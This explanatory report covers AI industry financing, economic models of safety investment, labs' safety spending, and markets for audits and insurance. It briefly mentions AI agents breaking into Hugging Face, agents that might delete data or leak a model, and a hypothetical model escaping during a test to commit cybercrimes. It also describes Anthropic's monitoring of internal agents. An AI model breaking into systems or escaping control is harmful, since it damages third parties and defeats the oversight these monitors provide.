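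Anthropic draws on one pool of compute for all its work, so these contracts don't determine how much goes to research. Training, research and internal use took at least 51% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Because Anthropic pays for most of its compute whether or not customers use it, a brief fall in demand could leave more for researchers, although a long one would leave Anthropic less able to sign new contracts.

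### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Microsoft and Nvidia invested about $15 billion in Anthropic, which will spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips, according to Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*. In another deal, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with chips and give it the right to acquire up to 10% of AMD's stock, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s network of deals is propping up the AI boom* (2025).

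Such deals can end up much smaller than announced. The Irish Times describes one that let Nvidia invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By March 2026, Nvidia had told investors that a $100 billion investment was "not in the cards" and that a $30 billion investment might be its last in OpenAI, according to BlockEden.xyz's *The Great AI Circular Financing Loop* (2026).

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that these deals remove an important restraint on spending, because an ordinary investor would press a start-up to spend less on infrastructure, while an investor that sells the infrastructure profits from the spending. The incentive is real, but the paper goes too far in claiming that discipline "disappears entirely". A supplier loses money on its shares if the start-up fails, and may owe money on its guarantees too. Anthropic's suppliers also have little formal control over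 its research. According to its prospectus, "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of its shares that generally carries no votes.

Broadcom could lose money if Anthropic's sales are poor, because it has guaranteed part of the debt that finances Anthropic's equipment. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of equipment. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the other $13.75 billion. The sale price could well be low, since fewer companies can use TPUs than Nvidia's chips.

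Anthropic can also pay some of its rent to Broadcom in convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can swap for shares. UA.News reports that the interest rate on these notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions.

If Anthropic earned much less revenue than expected, it would probably order fewer chips. Broadcom and Google would lose sales, Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic would lose value, and lenders might call on the guarantees. All of these companies would then have less to spend on AI. When five connected companies raise their AI budgets, forecasters should therefore count it as much less evidence than five independent decisions, because all five may depend on the same prediction about demand.

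### Bets with little revenue

Investors also fund capabilities that have hardly any customers yet, such as robotics, world models (which learn to predict how physical surroundings change) and AI for science. The growth rate in the break-even formula is of little use when $R_0$ is close to zero, so investors instead weigh a small chance of success against a very large payoff. A $300 million investment with a 5% chance of success breaks even on average only if success is worth $6 billion to investors in today's money.

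The table lists some of the largest rounds that companies announced or the press reported between January 2025 and March 2026.

| Company | Field | Round and lead or notable investor | Earlier money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Humanoid robots | More than $1 billion, September 2025, Parkway Venture Capital | $675 million in 2024 |
| Physical Intelligence | General-purpose robot software | $600 million, November 2025, Alphabet's fund CapitalG | $400 million in 2024 |
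| Skild AI | General-purpose robot software | About $1.4 billion, January 2026, SoftBank | $300 million in 2024 |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion, February 2026, including $200 million from the software company Autodesk | $230 million in 2024 |
| AMI Labs | World models | About $1 billion, March 2026, several joint leads | None; this was its first round |
| Lila Sciences | Automated laboratories | $350 million, September and October 2025, Braidwell and Collective Global | $200 million in March 2025 |
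| Periodic Labs | AI for materials science | $300 million, September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz | None; this was its first round |

Five of the seven companies had raised follow-on funding, but this is weak evidence that their research works. The new rounds came about six to 19 months after the rounds in the table, usually before there was much revenue, so they mostly show that investors still had similar expectations. The table also leaves out companies that failed to raise more, such as K-Scale Labs, a maker of low-cost humanoid robots that shut down in November 2025.

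A robotics start-up's funding is good evidence that robotics research will happen this year, but not that it will continue for five years. Anthropic's compute leases, by contrast, are decent evidence of how much compute it will have in 2030, but they don't indicate what it will study. The start-ups also depend partly on the larger boom, since Nvidia or its venture arm invested in at least five of the seven. Lower chip profits could therefore make their next rounds harder to raise.

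### How earlier funding ended

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work in AI, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, Lighthill argued that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so quickly with the size of a problem that methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones. The council cut support at most of the British universities working on AI, and large-scale public funding returned only with the Alvey programme in 1983.

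In the British case, disappointing results came first, but the council was probably losing patience before Lighthill submitted his report. The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), found that the council had influenced the apparently independent report early on.

A cheaper substitute ended the market for Lisp machines. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language for AI. Many programmers loved these machines, but by about 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well enough for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. The machines also ran expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Demand for those was weakening too, but cheaper workstations would have hurt both companies even in a healthy market.

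Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build highly parallel computers that could reason with logic, and funded it for the full ten years at a total of roughly ¥54 billion. The project produced working machines but not the conversation and translation abilities described in its early plans, and general-purpose computers improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy specialised ones. The project ended because of these results, and the ministry found no commercial successor and gave the software away. The funding counts as sustained because it lasted several budget cycles, even though the research largely failed.

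### Whether present funding will last

AI companies today have far more revenue than the projects that lost funding in the 1970s and 1980s. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, because lenders committed nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic announced when it was much smaller. Anthropic also has time to recover from a bad year, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against about $70 billion of commitments due within 12 months. It has since raised most of the $81.3 billion from its stock market debut and another $26 billion from a private sale involving Google, Nvidia and other technology companies, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

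Customers do not seem to be leaving, either. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. The long-term outlook is less reassuring, because many expected to wait years for a payoff.

Investors are more nervous. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Before Anthropic went public, prospective buyers' estimates of its value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The company still raised a record amount, but such a fast drop shows how much of the funding depends on expectations.

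Loan prices are also hard to reconcile with share prices. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, found that private lenders charged AI companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. Lenders were treating AI companies as no riskier than usual, even though shareholders expected exceptionally high profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits. Both could be partly right, though, since a company can repay its loans and still disappoint its shareholders.

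In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. By June, the Bank for International Settlements was warning in its annual report that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets on a scale comparable to 2008, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

The most likely way for funding to end may be a version of what happened to Lisp machines. If cheap models became good enough for most customers, the companies with the largest compute bills could lose their margins even while AI was more useful than ever. In the invented example, a fall in margin from 40% to 30% turned a gain into a loss, even though revenue still grew by 40% a year.

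Compute that AI companies have already contracted for will probably keep arriving for several years, because cancelling is difficult and many suppliers and lenders need the deals to succeed. Further growth is much less secure because it requires new contracts. Any change may show up early in Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, because either company can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, the deal accounts for about $37 billion of Anthropic's estimated $103 billion yearly bill.

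## Which safety work AI developers fund from their own profits

AI developers pay for some safety research themselves because it helps them sell their products. If a law firm's AI assistant invents court cases, the firm may cancel its subscription, so the developer has a commercial reason to make the assistant more truthful. Safety work that also makes the product more valuable to its buyer is *jointly useful*. In a well-known example published in 2022, OpenAI trained models on people's rankings of model answers. People preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

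Other safety work doesn't help sales, or helps only many years later, so developers have less commercial reason to pay for it.

### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the commercial incentive mathematically. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, which build products with it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency faces a fine or damage to its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make such mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

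The game has four stages. First, the provider chooses how much safety training to do ($n$). Second, each firm negotiates a fee with the provider. Third, each firm decides how much safety training to add ($k$). Fourth, the firms set their output and compete for customers. Everyone maximises profit at each stage and anticipates what the others will do later.

Safety training lowers a firm's cost for each unit it sells:

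$$\text{cost per unit} = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ is the penalty for accidents that more training would have prevented, and $\beta$ is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. The provider's training is less relevant to each firm's task than the firm's own training, so Tsoy raises the provider's training to the power $\rho$ (its transferability, between 0 and 1). The provider's $n$ includes one unit for the safety that the model starts with.

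Each firm wants its total safety training to reach

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where $A$ is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises, and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of its own training. The provider's contribution counts towards this total, and the firm adds the rest. If $\beta$ is 1 and $bA/\lambda$ is 10,000, each firm wants 100 units. Quadrupling the accident penalty only doubles this to 200, because each further unit of training prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

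### Why the provider does too little

The provider's safety training helps every firm at once, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. With many firms, it is therefore cheaper for the industry if the provider does more of the work. But the provider has to pay for its training before it negotiates fees, and the firms then keep part of the benefit. If firms pay by subscription and still do some training themselves, the provider chooses

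$$n = \left(m \phi \rho \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

where $m$ is the number of firms, $\phi$ is the provider's bargaining power, and $\lambda_p$ is its price for a unit of training. To find the amount that maximises everyone's combined profit, remove $\phi$ from the formula.

Suppose there are ten firms, a transferability of 0.5, equal training costs and a provider with half the bargaining power. The provider chooses $(10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5)^2 = 6.25$ units, but the joint optimum is $(10 \times 0.5)^2 = 25$.

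In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe. Its 6.25 units are worth 2.5 to each firm, so each firm adds 97.5 to reach 100. If the provider supplied 25 units, they would be worth 5 to each firm, so each would add 95. The provider would do 18.75 more units of work, and the ten firms would do 25 fewer in total.

The provider's lack of full bargaining power reduces safety itself when the provider does so much training that the firms add none. In this example, that requires more than 400 firms, if $bA/\lambda$ stays at 10,000. With 1,000 firms, the provider would supply training worth about 136 units to each of them, compared with about 171 if it had all the bargaining power. This case may better describe a company like Anthropic, which has 11,900 large customers. Most of them presumably don't compete with each other as the firms in Tsoy's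 model do, but many probably rely on Anthropic for nearly all their safety training.

### Why competing firms can do too much

Competition can push the firms in the opposite direction. A travel agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The agency gains from those extra sales, but the industry gains nothing when a customer switches agencies.

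Tsoy measures how similar the firms' products are on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten firms and a similarity of 0.5, each firm in the example still wants 100 units of safety training, but the industry would make the most profit at 50. Counting buyers' benefit from cheaper products as well raises the optimum to about 97. That figure leaves out any harm to buyers that the firms don't pay for, so it doesn't show that the firms are overspending on safety.

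More competition doesn't always lead to more safety, though. When another firm enters the market, the others each sell less, so safety training saves each of them less money.

How much safety training the provider funds also depends on how it charges. If it charges for each use, firms produce less, and the provider collects less in fees than the firms lose in profit. In the example, the provider would then choose about 4.1 units of safety training instead of 6.25. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so its incentive may be closer to the weaker one.

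### Fines, audits and subsidies

Fines for accidents raise $b$, so firms do more safety training. Transferring existing liability from the firms to the provider has no such effect in Tsoy's model, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost.

Audits help only if the standard is higher than what companies already do. In the example, each finished product already gets 100 units of training, so requiring 80 would change nothing, while requiring 150 would make each firm add another 50. If the regulator instead audited the provider and required 25 units, each product would still end up at 100, but the industry would waste less money.

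Subsidies work best when they go to whoever would otherwise stop early. If a government paid three quarters of the firms' training costs, the firms would double their total to 200 units. Subsidising the provider would mostly replace work the firms were already doing themselves, unless they were doing none.

Fines and strict standards also reduce profits, so some firms might stop using AI and the provider might leave the market. Subsidies avoid this problem but need public money.

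Tsoy's results are a guide to the direction of these effects rather than their size. The model excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller accidents, such as toxic answers, that become steadily rarer with more data. It assumes that firms are alike, that regulators enforce rules perfectly, and that AI lowers costs too little to drive any firm out of business. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with what AI companies tell investors. Leaving out catastrophes matters even more for safety funding, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it causes.

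### When a weak rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak rule can make products less safe. In its simplest model, a developer creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They first agree on how to share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety. The developer then decides how much safety to provide, and the specialist decides how much to add.

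In the numerical example, with no regulation and an equal split of revenue, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop working on safety altogether, because the specialist would rather do all 0.49 itself than lose the business. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's profit falls to almost nothing.

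Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire. But rules on both companies can help everyone. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. Both companies would have liked to do this without the rules, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

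Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. One important difference is that Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall when the developer does less, because they want a particular total. Without a binding rule, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer does. Timing probably matters too, since Tsoy's provider can charge more for a safer model, while Laufer and colleagues' developer has already agreed on its share.

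A customer who tries a finished model before paying for it is closer to Tsoy's version. A weak rule seems more likely to backfire when a company has a long-term revenue-sharing deal, because that case is closer to the other version.

### Sorting safety work by commercial return

In both models, companies fund safety because failures reduce their own income. The commercial return on a type of safety work therefore depends on how much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on the developer or its customers, and how soon.

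| Safety work | Who bears the cost of failure | Likely commercial return |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Customers, who can leave | High |
| Security | The developer, its customers and sometimes outsiders | High for the developer's own systems, lower for outsiders' |
| Misuse filters | Mostly victims who never bought the product | Mixed, depending on law and publicity |
| Interpretability | Depends on the faults that it would have revealed | Low so far, but could rise |
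| Work on future systems | Possibly everyone, years from now | Lowest |

Reliability research is the clearest case of work that serves both safety and profit. Security research also serves both, because a thief who copied a model could sell access to it without paying for the research. Developers have less incentive to prevent harm that falls on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

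Misuse filters can reduce a developer's sales even when they work perfectly. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules, which implies about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those customers may have broken rules that have little to do with safety, and Anthropic could presumably have sold some of the compute they used to others. Even so, a company that looks harder for misuse stands to lose more customers. Filters also block some harmless requests, which annoys legitimate customers.

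It is less clear whether developers will fund interpretability research from their own profits. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). That could create a market for some interpretability research. A bank, for example, is an obvious buyer for research that explains why a model rejected a loan application. But the bank may not need to know whether the model has hidden goals, and research on that question has no obvious buyer.

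Research on controlling much more capable future systems has the weakest commercial case, because it may not be useful for years and competitors could use published results for free. But the commercial case for a line of research can improve. Researchers studied training on human preferences partly as a way to make AI systems follow goals that are difficult to write down, and it later improved OpenAI's products.

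### What the companies publish

AI companies rarely disclose how many people work on each safety topic, so published papers are easier to count than staff. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams classified 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 by topic. They found few or none on models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them, on the safety of interactions between many AI systems, or on systems designed to be safe from the start. They also expected the companies to keep having little incentive to work on these topics.

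This supports the idea that companies neglect research with a low commercial return, but interpretability fits less well. It was one of the better-represented topics even though few customers were paying for it. Some companies may fund it because their founders and researchers care about it, and publishing it can help them recruit. Anthropic has since published prominent work on deliberately misaligned models, so a forecast based only on weak commercial incentives would have been too pessimistic about that topic.

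Paper counts are also seriously biased, because companies keep much of their security and misuse work secret so that attackers can't learn from it. Companies have relatively strong commercial incentives to work on these topics, so the true differences between topics could be larger than the differences in paper counts.

### How much Anthropic spends

Anthropic's September draft prospectus did not include a figure for its safety spending, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic wrote that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, but also that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. These statements are compatible if Anthropic expects safety work to be profitable in general but can't tell which work will be.

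Neither statement is strong evidence of what customers want. A prospectus has to attract investors while protecting the company from lawsuits if things go badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the public version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic also warned that it might not achieve that purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound more like a normal business.

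Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. The company counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The 6% therefore leaves out some of the work that helps both, which the company has most reason to fund.

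If safety received 6% of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for training, research and internal use, safety spending would be about $360 million for the first half of 2026. McAleese's older estimate was about $15 million a year for all of Anthropic's safety work. The new figure could be far off, since one week may not be typical and some internal use isn't research. Still, estimates based on salaries now seem to miss most of what a large developer spends on safety.

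The 6% could also understate safety's share of the company's effort. Anthropic said that safety research usually needs less compute than training leading models, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Safety could therefore have a much larger share of the company's researchers than of its chips.

News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and the Indian Express describe it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case it doesn't measure safety work. The first interpretation has more support, but basing a forecast on it would be unwise.

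The boundary between safety and capability research is also debatable. Anthropic argues that it needs more powerful AI to make AI safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. The argument has some merit, since researchers can't test safeguards for a capability that no model has. But a broad enough version of it could justify counting almost any capability spending as safety spending. Anthropic also acknowledged in the draft that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

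New shareholders would find it hard to make Anthropic cut unprofitable safety work, because its founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board. But if the founders decided to spend less on safety, outside shareholders would find it just as hard to stop them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The research concerned future systems and had almost no immediate commercial return.

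The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team 20% and had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

The outcome fits the commercial ranking, but it is only one case, and company politics may have contributed. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November, and Altman returned within days.

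The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount wouldn't grow as the company acquired more. If its compute grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also published no regular accounts of how much compute the team received, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was keeping the promise.

Anthropic's 6% is better evidence than OpenAI's 20% because it describes compute that safety researchers actually used, although Anthropic measured it itself. Repeated measurements would be more useful, because a single week can't show whether the funding lasts.

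### Spending after the 2026 incidents

The agent incidents of 2026 should have increased the commercial return on security. Businesses are less likely to give an AI agent access to their systems if they have read about agents breaking into someone else's. In Tsoy's model, this is a rise in $b$, which leads companies to do more safety work. More of the extra money would probably go to preventing similar break-ins than to research on problems that have not yet caused a public incident.

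Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is an example of security work with a strong commercial return. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform, according to Mint. An automated system checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff examined about 50 of the most serious cases.

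Anthropic would probably need much of this monitoring even if it cared only about its own research. An agent that deletes data or leaks a model can seriously harm the company, and people couldn't check a billion decisions a month by hand. Anthropic will therefore probably keep funding this work as long as it relies on large numbers of agents, even if the public forgets the incidents.

A safety budget that counts only salaries and compute leaves out sales lost to delays. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The delay could have cost far more in lost sales than the company spent on fixing the problem. It is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up income for safety.

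Staff moves can mislead in the opposite direction, by making existing safety spending look new. If a company responded to a break-in by moving 20 interpretability researchers to security, its security team would grow but its total safety staff would not. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's role in research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute, so a move like this might hardly show up. Forecasters would need staff and compute figures for each safety topic from before and after an incident to tell whether it brought in new money or just redirected existing work.

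## Firms that sell evaluation, security and insurance

Independent firms also sell safety services to AI developers and to businesses that use AI. A safety service is easiest to sell when it has an identifiable buyer, the buyer can measure the result, and buying it avoids a loss or fulfils a legal duty. Good research that doesn't meet one of these conditions may struggle to find customers.

A company has a financial reason to pay for protection only against losses it would bear itself. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $50 million break-in, and monitoring software would halve that chance. If the company would bear the whole loss, the software is worth about $1 million a year to it. If $40 million of the loss would fall on its customers, the software is worth only $200,000 a year to the company, even though it prevents just as much harm. A legal duty to monitor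 agents could give the company reason to pay the full $1 million if the penalty for ignoring it was large enough.

| Service | Likely buyer | What the buyer can measure | Loss or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security | Any business that connects AI to its systems | Attacks blocked | Break-ins at the buyer |
| Model evaluation | A few leading developers | How often a model completes a dangerous task | A harmful release, though much of the harm may fall on others |
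| Interpretability tools | Developers, and laboratories with specialised models | Fewer errors, but not the absence of hidden goals | An unreliable product |
| Audits | Developers covered by a law | Whether the developer followed its written rules | Fines |
| Insurance | Businesses that use AI agents | The payout after an accident | Part of a large loss |

AI security passes these tests most easily. It has many potential buyers, and they can try a product by attacking their own systems.

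Model evaluation is harder to sell because only a few companies train the most capable models. If an evaluation reveals a danger that delays a release, the delay can also cost the developer far more than the evaluation did. A reassuring result may only mean that the tests were too easy, so a developer can't always tell a thorough evaluation from a weak one.

### Start-ups and acquisitions

Large security companies have bought several AI security start-ups. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for more than $600 million, F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera for a reported $300 million. Protect AI and Lakera had each raised several rounds of funding before these deals. The prices are decent evidence of demand, because the buyers already sold security products to many businesses. They are weaker evidence that the start-ups' research will continue,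 since a new owner can move the researchers to other work without announcing it.

Fewer evaluation companies have raised large sums. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025 and was reportedly earning millions of dollars a year. Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find weaknesses in their AI applications, raised $18.4 million in July 2025, about a year after its $5 million first round. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy the company.

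In insurance, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, raised a first round of $15 million in July 2025.

Goodfire has shown that investors will fund interpretability more than once. It raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Less than a year later, it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and at least five earlier investors took part again, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, a post by one of those investors, lists research, partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences, and the company's main product as uses for the money.

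Goodfire did not include a revenue figure in its announcement, so the funding round is evidence of what investors expect rather than what customers pay. It advertises results that a customer could check. It halved the rate at which a language model made things up, and it found possible signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying what a biological model had learned. Goodfire still does basic research, but the need to make sales could gradually shift its work towards reliability and medicine, and away from the search for hidden goals in AI models.

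### Laws that create buyers

A law can create demand for a service that few companies would buy voluntarily. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit rule in SB 315 covers companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These companies must pay for an audit every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

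This demand is fairly dependable but small. If ten developers qualified and each paid $2 million a year for audits, the market would be worth $20 million annually, less than a seventh of Goodfire's latest round. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic brings in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. Developers will probably comply anyway, because breaking a safety law could drive away customers and lead to stricter rules.

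*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits check whether a developer followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. This makes the result easier to measure, but a developer could pass more easily with a vague plan than with a demanding one. Spending on audits could therefore grow without much new safety research.

Illinois built on laws in California and New York, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). If California and New York also adopted Illinois's audit rule, developers would find it harder to avoid. Auditors might not earn much more, though, because one audit could satisfy all three states.

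California has so far done more to regulate AI auditors than to create demand for them. In 2026 it passed SB 813, which establishes how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 813, written before the bill passed, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". These laws should make it easier to find a competent auditor, but they do not appear to require developers to hire one.

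In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to have an independent outsider assess their safety controls, in addition to checks by an internal team and a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. It doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could arguably keep its promise with a brief review or a free evaluation from a nonprofit.

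The accord could still produce some sales before 2028, since companies don't have to wait for the Illinois deadline. But these sales are much less certain than the Illinois audits, which will go ahead unless lawmakers or courts change the rule first.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor has a reason to please the developer that pays it. Under an annual audit rule, next year's fee may depend on this year's report. Ownership can create a similar conflict. Few people would trust Promptfoo to judge OpenAI's models independently once OpenAI owned it, and Anthropic's investment in Goodfire raises a similar but milder concern.

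The Illinois law addresses this with rules on auditors' competence, conflict-of-interest screening and publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Publication lets outsiders criticise a lenient auditor. California's registry adds standards for independence. Under the version of the bill that CalMatters summarises, a state agency could investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. An auditor removed from the registry could lose many clients, so the threat of removal might outweigh its fear of losing one.

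These rules leave the developer paying the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a stronger remedy on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. For one group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

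The same approach would probably help with AI audits, but perhaps less than with pollution audits, which an inspector can check by measuring a chimney's emissions again. An AI audit is harder to check because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe.

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, avoids taking payment from developers for its evaluations, so it needs donors. It still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

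### Why an insurer might fund research

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to look for problems, because it loses money if it misses one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers could therefore fund some of the safety research that developers neglect. Trout works for AIUC, so he has an interest in this conclusion, although AIUC did not fund his paper.

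Insurance can also make accidents more likely. A company has less reason to be careful when someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, charging careful ones less and refusing to cover reckless ones. They can also fund research that prevents accidents. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

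Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product, such as an AI model escaping during a test and committing serious cybercrimes. Developers have little commercial reason to prevent these catastrophes themselves.

For example, suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Halving that chance would save society $50 million a year on average, but it would save the developer only $5 million, because the developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a law then made the developer buy $20 billion of insurance, which Trout gives as roughly the most that commercial insurers could provide. If the premium equalled the expected payout, and the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen, halving the risk would also cut the premium by $10 million. The developer would then save $15 million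 a year, three times as much as before but less than a third of the benefit to society.

Competing insurers would still underfund research because some of the benefits would go to their rivals. Suppose a $40 million project would reduce the AI industry's expected insurance claims by $60 million. If six insurers each covered a sixth of the industry, each would save $10 million, so none would pay for the project alone. A single insurer covering the whole industry would save the full $60 million.

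Trout suggests two ways to pool the savings. In a *mutual*, the AI companies would own the insurer together. In a *joint underwriting association*, several insurers would share the risk with regulators' permission. If membership were compulsory, no developer could leave the others to pay for research. Trout expects such an insurer to support research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, testing for dangerous capabilities, and possibly interpretability. He doesn't expect it to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' current products.

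American nuclear power is Trout's main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners set up a mutual insurer and an institute to inspect plants and do safety research. Owners have to join the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and inspection results affect their premiums. An ordinary insurer covered the industry before the accident, which suggests that insurance alone was not enough. But the government also put heavy pressure on plant owners, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the mutual.

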